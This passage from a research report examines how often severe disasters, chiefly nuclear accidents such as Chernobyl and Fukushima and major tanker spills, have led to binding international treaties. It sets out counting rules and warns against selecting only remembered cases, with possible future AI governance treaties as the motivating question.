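# How often catastrophes have produced binding international agreements

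## What counts as a catastrophe, a binding agreement and a link between them

States have written part of international law after disasters, including rules about lifeboats after shipwrecks, oil tankers after spills, epidemics after outbreaks and nuclear accidents after explosions. After other disasters, some just as bad, governments agreed only on voluntary guidance or on nothing at all.

Testing the popular claim that disasters make states sign treaties requires starting from the disasters and counting how many led to treaties. The usual example is Chernobyl, the Soviet nuclear reactor that exploded in April 1986, after which states adopted two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. Some people who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) expect, by the same reasoning, that a serious AI disaster would bring an AI treaty. Chernobyl alone cannot show whether they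 are right, since it is one event, remembered as an example because treaties followed. The count also needs fixed definitions of "catastrophe", "binding agreement" and "followed by", because loose ones would make it possible to link almost any treaty to a disaster.

### How a text comes to bind states

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so conventions, protocols and charters can all be treaties.

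A draft treaty becomes legally binding in several steps, sometimes years apart. Negotiators first fix the wording by adopting the text. At an international conference, this takes two thirds of the states present and voting, unless they choose a different rule. Adoption does not oblige any state to join. States then sign the treaty, but where it requires ratification, signing does not bind them. A signature authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the treaty-making process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A signatory must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, unless it makes clear that it will not join.

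Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999) explains that the gap between signing and ratifying gives governments time to win approval at home and pass the laws the treaty requires. A state that did not sign can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A treaty binds no state until it enters into force, even if many have ratified it. Treaties with many parties commonly require a set number of ratifications for this, and some also require certain kinds of state to be among them. Once in force, a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. A treaty on oil tankers can therefore be in force but not cover most of the world's tankers, if the states whose flags they fly have not joined.

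Treaties can take a long time to enter into force after they are adopted. States adopted the Vienna Convention in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties that involve international organisations, had still not entered into force when the United Nations published its guide in 1999.

States can also build on an existing treaty. A protocol is a further agreement that often adds specific duties to an earlier, vaguer convention, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances did for a 1985 convention. An amendment changes the treaty itself and by default does not bind a party that declines it. Some technical treaties use a quicker procedure called tacit acceptance, under which an amendment binds all parties by a set date unless enough of them object. A binding agreement here means any text that creates legal duties between states,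 whether a treaty, a protocol, or an amendment or regulation under a treaty. National laws do not count, even when they change practice around the world, as the United States' Oil Pollution Act did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989.

The alternative to a binding agreement is soft law, which consists of guidelines, declarations, codes and standards that states endorse without a legal duty to follow them. A government may well accept soft law when it would refuse a legal duty. Governments often prefer soft law because they can agree on it faster, don't have to ratify it, and can easily revise it if the facts turn out differently than expected.

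A text's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding. The Rio Declaration of 1992 set out aspirations, while the Joint Declaration of 1984 between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. A text is binding if the states intended it to create legal duties, which can be hard to establish. The International Law Commission, the United Nations' expert body for codifying international law, is still working on how to distinguish the two kinds of text. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, introduced its drafting committee's provisional definition of a non-binding agreement in June: a written agreement between states or international organisations that, as such, "does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. On the committee's approach, a clause disclaiming legal force is normally enough to show that the states did not intend to be bound, though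 other provisions may contradict it. Without such a clause, lawyers have to weigh several indications together, including the circumstances in which states adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards. Fife pointed to a dispute between Somalia and Kenya, in which the International Court of Justice had to consider more than the label "memorandum of understanding".

Most texts that follow disasters are easier to classify, because they contain ratification clauses or come from a body with a known power to make binding rules. Doubtful texts count as soft law unless the parties clearly intended to create duties. This rule is a judgement, and it slightly lowers the count of binding texts.

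### Why remembered cases mislead

Suppose someone divides the history of several fields, such as shipping and public health, into 200 ten-year windows. Suppose also that 120 windows begin with a severe disaster, the other 80 have none, and states adopt ten treaties, each in a different window.

| Invented example | A treaty followed | No treaty followed | Total | Share with a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
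| Windows with a disaster | 9 | 111 | 120 | 7.5% |
| Windows without a disaster | 1 | 79 | 80 | 1.25% |
| All windows | 10 | 190 | 200 | 5% |

Nine of the ten treaties (90%) followed a disaster, but only 9 of the 120 disasters (7.5%) led to a treaty. The lower figure is the relevant estimate of the chance that a future disaster will lead to a treaty. People who judge from memory arrive at the higher figure, because histories of law omit the 111 disasters that led to no treaty.

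Studying only the nine would be a mistake that political scientists call selection on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases because they show the outcome one wants to explain. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, traced this mistake through research on economic growth. Analysts had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all fast growers, found that all five governments had kept labour weak, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries in general from 1 to 4 for labour repression and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. The pattern disappeared in this larger group, where repression accounted for about 7% of the variation in growth and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Slow-growing countries, which the analysts had left out,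 had repressed labour just as often.

The same error is less obvious when cases are chosen by region or field. Among East Asian countries alone, repression and growth did have a quite strong positive correlation. But East Asia grew unusually fast in those decades, so choosing countries from that region was close to choosing them for their fast growth. Testing the treaty claim only on nuclear accidents and shipwrecks risks the same error, because both fields have a permanent international body whose job includes making rules. The sample should also include financial crises and cyberattacks.

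Counting how many disasters led to agreements gives the right share, but showing whether disasters matter also requires the rate at which agreements arise without them. Sekhon made this point in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) using Geddes's own data. Geddes had tested the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats help to cause social revolutions, using nine Latin American countries and allowing up to twenty years between a lost war and a revolution. Only one of eight serious defeats was followed by a revolution, in Bolivia, and two other revolutions occurred without a defeat, so Geddes doubted the theory. Sekhon compared that rate of one in eight with the rate in twenty-year periods without a defeat, which was about one in eighteen on a deliberately cautious estimate and about one in thirty-four if such periods were counted from all nine countries. Revolution was therefore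 rare in both cases but more frequent after a defeat. He agreed with Geddes about how to choose cases but criticized her for not comparing the two rates.

In the invented table, the same comparison shows treaties in 7.5% of the windows with a disaster and 1.25% of the quiet ones. A disaster there makes a treaty six times as likely, but more than nine in ten windows with a disaster still produce none. If six treaties came out of the quiet windows instead of one, the rate would be 7.5% in both rows, and disasters would make no difference. Yet nine of the fifteen treaties, or 60%, would still have a disaster behind them, because 60% of the windows contain one. Most treaties can therefore follow disasters even when disasters have no effect on whether treaties are made.

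Periods with and without disasters are hard to compare in practice, because few decades of shipping pass without a bad wreck and nobody keeps a list of quiet periods. Even a clean comparison could not rule out a hidden common cause. Sekhon gives the example of weak states, which may attract both invaders and revolutions. A busy, dangerous industry might likewise produce both accidents and the officials who draft treaties about them. The forward share therefore measures how often law follows disaster, but showing that the disaster caused the law requires separate evidence.

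Not all specialists in case studies have accepted this criticism. Seawright reports that other scholars disputed Geddes's argument and that it no longer gets sustained attention in work on qualitative methods. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, thought the worry about selection bias was legitimate but found that misunderstandings about the dependent variable sometimes stalled debates about it. Much of the dispute is about whether close study of a few cases can identify a cause. It has little bearing on frequency, because nobody can use a collection of treaties to work out what share of disasters led to one. Geddes thought studies of chosen successes were ideal for finding out how something came about, and the famous cases remain useful for that.

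### The counting rules

This report counts as a catastrophe any discrete event or crisis that does serious harm in more than one state or in a shared space such as the sea or orbit, or that exposes a danger of such harm. The definition therefore covers near misses and accidents confined to one country if they expose such a danger. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 released little radiation and harmed nobody abroad, but it showed how a reactor could fail, and a worse failure of that sort could send fallout across a border. Careful people could disagree about which events expose a danger of this kind.

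Events come from severity lists, which include events based on a measure of harm, such as deaths, tonnes of oil spilled or the level on the seven-point international scale for nuclear events, regardless of what law followed. The researcher fixes the list and the cut-off before looking up any legal result. Textbooks of international law would be a bad source of events because they tend to include a disaster because it produced some law.

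The cut-off for a catastrophe is a judgement that can change the result. If worse disasters produce more law, a long list with many moderate events will show a smaller share leading to binding agreements than a short list of the very worst. Van Bavel, Curtis and colleagues argue in *Disasters and History* (2020) that a well-prepared society can absorb a natural hazard that becomes a disaster elsewhere. A list based on death tolls therefore reflects weak preparation as well as violent shocks. It also leaves out close calls, such as a nuclear alert that ended without harm, which need a separate list ranked by how near they came to catastrophe.

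A binding text counts as following an event if states adopted it within ten years of the event and the event is named in the text's preamble, its negotiating record or the adopting body's own history. The ten-year limit applies to adoption rather than entry into force because ratification by many states is slow. The Vienna Convention, for example, took more than ten years after adoption to enter into force.

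The ten-year window is a convention, as was the twenty-year window Geddes used for revolutions. She chose twenty years because it seemed a reasonable time for a military threat to have its effect. A longer window catches slow negotiations, but it also catches more treaties that would have been adopted anyway. The choice can also determine whether a treaty that took effect is counted. After the *Titanic* sank in 1912, states adopted a convention on safety at sea in January 1914, but war broke out before it could take effect. The version that did enter into force dates from 1929, seventeen years after the sinking, so only the longer window includes it.

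The naming condition excludes agreements that merely happened to follow a catastrophe. It draws on materials that lawyers use to interpret treaties. The United Nations' convention on the law of treaties treats the preamble as part of a treaty's context and allows interpreters to consult the preparatory work and the circumstances in which the treaty was concluded. Requiring the preamble itself to name the catastrophe would be too strict. Neither of the two 1986 conventions on nuclear accidents mentions Chernobyl in its preamble, though the connection is widely accepted and the IAEA states it in its own accounts. Diplomats have reasons to leave a disaster out, especially when the state responsible is taking part in the negotiations.

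Official histories can instead overstate the link, because they are written after the fact and an organisation looks better if its rules responded to a famous tragedy than if they emerged from years of committee work. Accepting these histories as evidence will probably let in some weak links. Meeting the condition shows only that people involved connected the event with the text, not that there would have been no text without the event.

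This report counts global and regional texts separately. A global text is open to all states, or to all members of a worldwide organisation, while a regional one is open only to a limited group. The European Community's 1982 directive on industrial accident hazards, which followed the 1976 release of dioxin at Seveso in Italy, bound only the Community's member states. Counting it with worldwide conventions would raise the share of catastrophes that led to binding agreements, even though the directive did not cover most of the world's chemical plants. European directives also differ from most international agreements because they come from institutions with legislative powers that few international bodies have. They still count as regional law because they create duties for states under a treaty.

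Each event then receives one of five outcome classes.

| Outcome class | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New treaty in force | States adopted a new treaty or protocol, and it took effect | The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, after Chernobyl |
| Binding amendment | States changed a treaty, or regulations under one, and the change took effect | The 2005 revision of the International Health Regulations, after the SARS epidemic of 2003 |
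| Stalled treaty | States adopted a treaty, but it did not enter into force | The 1914 convention on safety of life at sea, after the *Titanic* |
| Soft law only | States endorsed guidance, a plan or a standard without legal duties | The IAEA's action plan on nuclear safety, after the Fukushima reactor accident of 2011 |
| No specific result | No international text followed that names the event | The 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank near Kyshtym in the Soviet Union |

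Each event goes into the highest class it qualifies for. A protocol that creates new duties counts as a new treaty, and one that only alters an older text counts as an amendment. The share of disasters that led to binding law is the share of events in the top two classes.

Events are ranked by the legal force of the resulting text. Ranking them by how much the text achieved would be more interesting but much harder to do consistently. Some treaties in force require little of their parties beyond what they already did, and a voluntary standard that every bank regulator applies may change more than such a treaty does. These treaties are still in the top class, so the size of that class doesn't measure how much safer anyone became.

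### Hard cases

Some harms develop too slowly to have a clear starting date. Mercury poisoned people around Minamata Bay in Japan for years before doctors officially reported the disease in 1956, and the ozone layer thinned gradually. We date such harms from when an official finding or a scientific publication made them public knowledge. For the ozone hole over Antarctica, that was 1985, two years before the Montreal Protocol. The Minamata Convention on mercury is named after the town and refers to the disease in its preamble, but states adopted it in 2013, fifty-seven years after the official report. It meets the naming condition but misses the time limit by nearly half a century. Calling the disease the cause of the treaty would stretch the claim being tested, which is about what governments do while a shock is fresh.

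The count excludes slow harms that had no such moment of discovery. That leaves out much of environmental law, including most of what states have agreed on climate change, and probably makes the count better suited to accidents and outbreaks than to gradual damage.

One disaster may lead to several treaties. This report counts disasters rather than treaties, so Chernobyl is one success however many conventions followed it. Counting each treaty separately would let a few famous disasters dominate the total.

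Cases in which several disasters lead to one agreement are harder to count. In 1978, for example, states adopted a protocol on pollution from ships after a series of tanker accidents over the previous two years. Counting each accident separately raises the share of disasters that led to law, although states negotiated only once. If the accidents are treated as a single event, somebody has to decide where the series begins and ends. The rule used here is to count every event that the record identifies, so a vague reference to "recent accidents" does not count for any particular ship. The number of distinct texts should also be given alongside the number of events, so that readers can see how much one negotiation has contributed.

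The list also includes disasters that governments hid. These are marked, and time is counted from public disclosure. They are included because secrecy is one of the ordinary reasons a disaster fails to produce law, and a government that expects trouble abroad has good reason to hide one. There is a fair case for removing them, since the popular claim concerns focusing events, which are sudden, visible harms that draw public and official attention to a problem. Foreign states could hardly write a treaty about an accident they had not heard of. Removing hidden events would raise the share of disasters with a legal result, because almost all of them end in the bottom class. The Kyshtym explosion, for example, contaminated a large area, but the Soviet government did not admit to it until 1989, although an émigré scientist had described it in print in 1976. Counting from either year gives the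 same outcome.

As of December 2026, the ten-year window is still open for any event after December 2016. The classification of these events is provisional, because a stalled treaty may still enter into force and an event that has produced only soft law may still lead to a convention. The window for COVID-19, counted from the World Health Organization's declaration of an international emergency in January 2020, closes in January 2030. Geddes warned about histories that stop at a convenient moment, using the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who studied inflation in Chile up to 1961. Prices had risen by 33% in 1959 and then by only 5% and 10% in the next two years, and Hirschman suggested that the country's competing groups would learn that the struggle behind inflation was futile. A few more years of data no longer supported that idea.

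## Nuclear accidents and nuclear close calls

The International Nuclear Event Scale already ranks nuclear accidents by severity. The IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly Western governments, introduced it in 1990. It rates events from 1 to 7 by the radiation released, the doses people received and the damage to the plant, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

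Seven accidents are rated level 5 or higher: Chalk River in Canada (1952), Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and Windscale in Britain (both 1957), Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986), Goiânia in Brazil (1987) and Fukushima in Japan (2011). The first six happened before the scale existed, so experts rated them afterwards, and published lists differ slightly. Some include the 1969 partial meltdown of a small reactor in a cavern at Lucens, Switzerland, while others put it at level 4. Including it would add one more accident that led to no treaty.

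The three earliest accidents, at Chalk River, Kyshtym and Windscale, produced no international law. Fuel melted in a research reactor at Chalk River five years before the IAEA existed. The other two accidents happened in the agency's first three months. The Soviet Union kept Kyshtym secret, but Britain could not hide Windscale, where a reactor caught fire and officials poured away the milk from some 500 square kilometres of farmland. States adopted conventions on compensation for nuclear damage in 1960 and 1963, but neither preamble mentions Windscale. The pressure for both came mainly from reactor suppliers and insurers, who wanted a limit on claims before they would do business.

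### Chernobyl: five months from explosion to treaty

The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn other countries. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Chernobyl* (1986), Sweden's radiation protection institute learned at about ten in the morning on 28 April of raised radiation at the Forsmark power plant, where gate monitors had sounded as employees left. The fallout had travelled more than a thousand kilometres. According to CBS News' *Almanac*, Moscow confirmed the accident only after Sweden had announced its readings. Tass, the Soviet news agency, reported little more than that a reactor had been damaged, "those affected" were receiving aid and a government commission had been set up. UPI (1986) reported the same day that the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels.

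No worldwide treaty had obliged the Soviet Union to give other countries information about the Chernobyl accident. Belgium's delegate later told a special session of the IAEA, according to its minutes, that his government had found three basic problems when the radioactive cloud arrived from 2,000 kilometres away. The first was that nobody had organised an international exchange of information.

Governments moved quickly to fill that gap. In early May, Australia proposed one agreement on notification and another on emergency assistance. West Germany pressed for special sessions of the IAEA's governing bodies, and on 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international regime of safe nuclear power. A week later the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states that directs its work, decided to convene government experts.

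The experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August. IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) lists experts from 62 states, including both superpowers, and representatives of ten international organisations. They worked from drafts by the agency's staff and approved both texts by consensus. The IAEA's General Conference, where all member states could vote, adopted the texts at a special session on 26 September, exactly five months after the explosion.

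The Convention on Early Notification took effect on 27 October 1986 and the Convention on Assistance four months later. They took effect quickly because each needed only three states to consent, followed by a thirty-day wait, and a state could consent simply by signing. Argentina's expert found the small number of states worrying, as a sign of "the interests which lay behind the convention".

Countries with nuclear industries had their own reasons for wanting a fast result. According to the IAEA (1986) record, Indonesia's delegate told the special session that Chernobyl had dealt nuclear energy a near-fatal blow and that the industry's future was at stake. Italy's expert said his government would find it hard to keep developing nuclear power without public support. A duty to warn neighbouring countries demanded little of these governments and gave them a measure they could show to frightened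 voters.

### What the drafters already had

The IAEA had been working on emergencies for decades. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces this work to an assistance plan of 1959, a Nordic agreement of 1963 and model agreements that the agency circulated in 1967. In February 1982 the Board asked for a new study of mutual assistance. The agency also sent governments a questionnaire that year, and 44 of the 56 that answered said they might not be adequately prepared to handle a major radiation accident alone.

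This effort produced two sets of voluntary guidelines. IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984) offered model terms that a state hit by an accident and those helping it could adopt. IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985) covered when and how to warn neighbouring states. The conventions drafted in 1986 reused much of both.

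| Subject | Voluntary guidelines, 1984–85 | Conventions, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| When to report | A release that has crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | The same test and the same phrase, applied to a list of facilities and activities |
| What to report | Facility, time, nature of the accident, features of the release, weather, monitoring results, protective measures | The same items in similar words, plus the cause |
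| Contact points | Reachable 24 hours a day | Available continuously |
| Who directs foreign helpers | The requesting state, while a leader named by the helpers runs their team | The same |
| Who answers for harm the helpers cause | The requesting state | The same, though a state may opt out when it joins |
| Joint emergency planning | Neighbours draw up and test plans together | No duty |

The main change was from "should" to "shall". The main provisions dropped were those on joint planning. Argentina's expert complained that the notification draft had omitted the guidelines' chapter on planning and weakened the one on reportable events. Iran's expert had proposed adding just a mention of advance planning, but withdrew the proposal after the American expert objected.

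Soviet and American experts had agreed on most of the content of the Chernobyl conventions before the accident, in the group that wrote the 1985 guidelines, but until 1986 they had left it voluntary. Chatham House, a London policy institute, therefore overstates the obstacle when it writes that Chernobyl forced through conventions that Cold War tensions had previously blocked. Austria's expert, whose government had been asking since 1979 for more attention to accidents that cross borders, said that turning the guidelines into conventions had needed considerable political will, and that the resulting compromise was still "somewhat disappointing". The accident probably created that political will, at a time when the IAEA could provide a text and a place to meet.

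### What the conventions require and leave out

Under Article 2 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986, reproduced by the Centre for International Law), a state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA, and any countries the accident may affect, what happened, when and where. It must then give them information that helps limit the harm. The duty covers any reactor, including military ones, as well as fuel plants, waste sites and radioactive materials in transport or use.

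The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does not require states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. Most delegations wanted states to report any accident that could send radiation across a border. Two of the five nuclear powers resisted, and the American expert disclosed that until the day before the final meeting he had been instructed to oppose any explicit or implicit reference to weapons. The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may" report other accidents. India's expert argued that if weapons were as safe as their owners claimed, the owners would have virtually nothing to report and no reason to refuse the duty. All five nuclear powers promised to report weapons accidents voluntarily, and Szasz's note in *International Atomic Energy Agency* (1986) refers to their statements.

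The threshold for reporting was the other weak point. Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that states be required to notify others whenever they took emergency measures to protect their own people. Outsiders could have checked whether a state had taken such measures. The adopted text lets the state where the accident happened judge whether radiation may reach another country and whether it would matter there. Under any honest reading, the Soviet government would have had to report Chernobyl at once, but a government that hoped to contain the news could still convince itself for a day or two that the threshold had not been met.

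The assistance convention requires even less. A state that receives a request for help must promptly say whether it can give any, but it may refuse (Centre for International Law, *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986). Luxembourg's expert objected that a country that caused an accident could charge its victims for helping them, and doubted that his government would sign. Watanabe's list of August 1987 includes Luxembourg under the notification convention but not under the assistance convention.

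Neither text sets safety standards for reactors, requires a state to pay for damage abroad or provides penalties, but Sweden's expert noted that states had never before accepted this type of duty to notify in a treaty open to all. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

### The 1994 convention and its peer reviews

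A treaty on reactor safety itself took another eight years. Negotiations followed an IAEA conference in 1991. By then, the end of communist rule had let Western engineers inspect the Soviet-designed plants of eastern Europe. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996.

The convention applies to civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must license its plants, assess their safety, prepare for emergencies and keep its regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. If a plant falls short, the party must make all reasonably practicable improvements and, if those are not enough, plan to shut it down. The timing of the shutdown may take account of the country's energy needs, which gives a government that depends on an old reactor considerable room to delay closing it.

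The parties supervise one another. At least every three years, each reports in writing on how it is meeting its duties. The others read the report, send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna, mostly behind closed doors. The IAEA provides the secretariat but has no power under the convention to inspect a plant or punish a party. The preamble, which *Nuclear Safety* (2019) reproduces, describes the treaty as an "incentive Convention" and commits its parties to "fundamental safety principles" rather than detailed standards. It is hard to measure how much pressure a foreign regulator's critical question puts on a government, and the effect probably varies with how much that government minds embarrassment.

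Chernobyl was part of the background to the talks on the 1994 treaty, along with the collapse of the Soviet bloc and Western money for repairing the bloc's reactors. How much the accident contributed to that treaty doesn't affect the count, because the conventions of 1986 already put Chernobyl in the top class.

### Three Mile Island and Goiânia

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, seven years before Chernobyl, frightened people in many countries. Some 140,000 people left the surrounding area, Sweden and West Germany each debated their own nuclear plants, and governments around the world asked Washington for its technical reports. Almost all the remedies were national. The United States tightened operator training and evacuation planning, and foreign regulators copied what they found useful.

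After the Three Mile Island accident, the IAEA reviewed its safety standards, which stayed voluntary, and in 1982 it set up Operational Safety Review Teams. These teams of foreign specialists spend about three weeks at a plant and recommend improvements, but only if the host government invites them. The accident also drew attention to the agency's role in emergencies, which helped bring about the guidelines of 1984–85. No foreign country had suffered fallout or been denied information, so no government had an obvious treaty obligation to demand of the United States. Three Mile Island therefore counts as having produced only soft law, although the guidelines later served as the first draft of the treaties adopted after Chernobyl.

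The Goiânia accident involved a radiotherapy source rather than a reactor. In September 1987 two men took the source from an abandoned clinic and sold it for scrap. Families handled the glowing caesium powder inside, and four people died. The danger existed wherever hospitals lost track of old equipment, but the IAEA didn't issue a code of conduct on radioactive sources until 2000, and the code was voluntary. In September 1997, about a week before the ten-year window closed, states adopted a convention on radioactive waste that has a short article on disused sources. The convention's text doesn't mention Goiânia and deals mostly with spent fuel and reactor waste. The accident goes into the bottom class, though a clear reference to it in the negotiating record would move it to the top one.

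### Why Fukushima produced less law

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan rated the accident at level 7, the same as Chernobyl. Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, proposed in June that the agency should review one reactor in ten, chosen at random. The Action Plan that member states endorsed that September left out his proposal and called for each country with nuclear power plants to voluntarily host at least one review mission in the next three years.

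Switzerland made the serious attempt at binding law in late 2013, when it proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to avoid releases causing long-term contamination outside the site. Existing plants would have had to work towards the same objective. This was the expensive part, because it could have meant refitting old reactors with filters, stronger containment and extra cooling. Opponents, including the United States and Russia, argued that ratification would take years and leave some states under the new rule and others under the old one. This was true, but the argument also served the interests of countries with large fleets of ageing plants.

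In February 2015 the parties held a diplomatic conference on the proposal but did not reach consensus, so they adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration states much the same aim as the proposal for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular assessments and for safety improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". It is not legally binding, but the parties agreed to discuss it in their peer reviews.

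Several differences between the two accidents could each help explain the result. Chernobyl exposed the lack of a rule that was easy to create, and by 2011 that rule existed and Japan was reporting to the IAEA under it. Fukushima exposed weak sea defences and a regulator too close to the industry, which other governments could call Japanese problems. Most of its fallout went over the Pacific, so few of those governments had contaminated farms or angry farmers. In 1986 the IAEA already had agreed guidelines that could be turned into binding rules, whereas the Swiss text appeared more than two years after Fukushima.

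Procedure also made the 1994 convention harder to amend. The 1986 conventions each needed only three consents to enter into force. Without consensus, an amendment to the 1994 convention needs the votes of two thirds of all parties, then ratification by three quarters of them, and it binds only those that ratify it. A determined minority could therefore block an amendment, though it could not have kept the early-notification treaty from entering into force.

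Events in Europe suggest that cost and procedure mattered more than a lack of alarm. In July 2014 the European Union amended its nuclear safety directive, citing Fukushima in the preamble and setting an objective close to the Swiss one. The directive binds every member state, and ministers could adopt it by a qualified majority. Fukushima thus led to binding regional law and to soft law worldwide. The accident also prompted Japan to join a 1997 convention on compensation, giving it enough members to enter into force in 2015. The count excludes that effect because the convention was adopted before the accident.

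### Two weapons cases: Castle Bravo and Cuba

The accident scale does not cover nuclear weapons, but the strongest nuclear treaty to follow a shock may be the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which is usually attributed to two earlier events.

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The yield was about 15 megatons, about two and a half times the prediction. Fallout reached inhabited atolls of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The boat's radio operator died six months later, and Japanese shoppers stopped buying tuna. In April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill on testing, and a test ban stayed on the diplomatic agenda from then on.

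It took nine years to agree on a nuclear test ban. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union opened formal talks in 1958 and suspended testing until the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. The talks stalled over inspection. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors, whom the Soviet Union regarded as spies. On 27 August 1962, Britain and the United States proposed a treaty banning tests everywhere except underground, which each side could verify from a distance, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

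The Cuban missile crisis began seven weeks later, when American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles on the island. For nearly two weeks the two governments were close to war and had trouble communicating. A long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, on 26 October took almost twelve hours to reach Washington in full. On 28 October, as the crisis ended, President Kennedy wrote back that the two governments should give priority to a test ban.

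The agreement that resulted most directly from the Cuban missile crisis set up the "hotline" between Washington and Moscow. People had suggested such a link before, and American disarmament proposals had included one, but neither government had treated it as urgent. In June 1963 they signed a memorandum of understanding to set up a teleprinter circuit. The United States published the memorandum in its treaty series, so it counts here as a binding agreement, though a bilateral one. It did not require inspections or arms reductions.

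The test ban is harder to attribute. Governments still disagreed through the spring of 1963 about the number of inspections for a complete ban, so the missile crisis the previous October had not been enough to settle that question. In July Khrushchev accepted a ban of the kind he had refused the previous summer. Negotiators finished the text in Moscow within two weeks, and the treaty entered into force that October. The crisis may have changed his mind, but so may his worsening quarrel with China, which made an understanding with Washington more attractive. Each side had also completed a large series of atmospheric tests by then. The preamble's stated aim of ending radioactive contamination reflects the fear that Castle Bravo spread. That test explains why governments were discussing a ban at all, but not why they agreed in 1963 rather than in 1958.

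Both events meet the counting rules. The treaty came within ten years of Castle Bravo, with seven months to spare, and American government histories connect the *Lucky Dragon* with the test ban and the missile crisis with the hotline. But these cases were chosen because they are remembered, so they can't be counted in the share for the severity list. A fair list of close calls would also include the night in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missiles. The public learned of it only in the 1990s, and no agreement followed.

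### Outcome classes

| Event | Scale level | Worldwide outcome | Main texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalk River, 1952 | 5 | No specific result | None |
| Kyshtym, 1957 | 6 | No specific result | None |
| Windscale, 1957 | 5 | No specific result | None |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 5 | Soft law only | IAEA guidelines, 1984–85 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 7 | New treaty in force | Notification and assistance conventions, 1986 |
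| Goiânia, 1987 | 5 | No specific result | None |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 7 | Soft law only; binding amendment in the European Union | Action Plan, 2011; Vienna Declaration, 2015 |
| *Castle Bravo, 1954* | Outside the scale | New treaty in force | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 |
| *Cuban missile crisis, 1962* | Outside the scale | New treaty in force, bilateral | Hotline memorandum, 1963 |

On this classification, one of the seven accidents on the severity list led to worldwide binding law. Three Mile Island would also qualify under a literal reading of the naming condition, because the experts from Iran and India both mentioned it during the 1986 negotiations, seven years after it happened. However, India's expert also mentioned the chemical disaster at Bhopal and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the notification convention can't reasonably be called a result of Bhopal. A passing comparison is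 too weak a link, so a mention counts only if the speaker or author gives the event as a reason for the text.

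## Tanker spills and shipwrecks

ITOPF, a non-profit body that represents most of the world's tanker owners, ranks the largest tanker spills since 1967 by tonnes of oil lost. The top three in its *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* are the *Atlantic Empress*, which spilled 287,000 tonnes off Tobago in 1979, the *ABT Summer*, with 260,000 tonnes far out in the Atlantic in 1991, and the *Castillo de Bellver*, with 252,000 tonnes off South Africa in 1983.

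No treaty followed any of these three. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that makes rules for shipping, often explains a rule by naming the wreck that prompted it. IMO's *Tanker safety* links rules to the *Erika* and the *Prestige*, two much smaller spills, but does not mention the three largest. Of the ten largest spills, only the *Amoco Cadiz* (fourth) and the *Torrey Canyon* (seventh) appear to have led to binding worldwide law. A general history can leave out a minor link between a spill and a rule, so this result would change if a committee paper gave one of the other eight as the reason for a rule.

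### What the *Torrey Canyon* exposed

The *Torrey Canyon* ran onto a reef between Cornwall and the Scilly Isles on 18 March 1967 and lost about 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, which fouled beaches in England and France. A Bermudian company owned the ship, which flew the Liberian flag, had an Italian crew and was carrying oil for BP. The law did little to help the two governments stop the oil or recover their costs, as the Australian judge Steven Rares recounts in *Ships that Changed the Law* (2017).

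On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the authority of the state where it is registered. Martínez Gutiérrez, in *Nairobi Convention*, traces the later treaty on intervention to the wreck's position outside Britain's territorial sea. For ten days the British government left the ship to its owners' salvage team, and a junior minister said the government had no legal responsibility for what had happened. Then the navy and air force bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. When a man who leased an island claimed damages, the owners' lawyers replied that the bombing had released most of the oil. According to Rares, almost all of it had leaked out before the bombing began.

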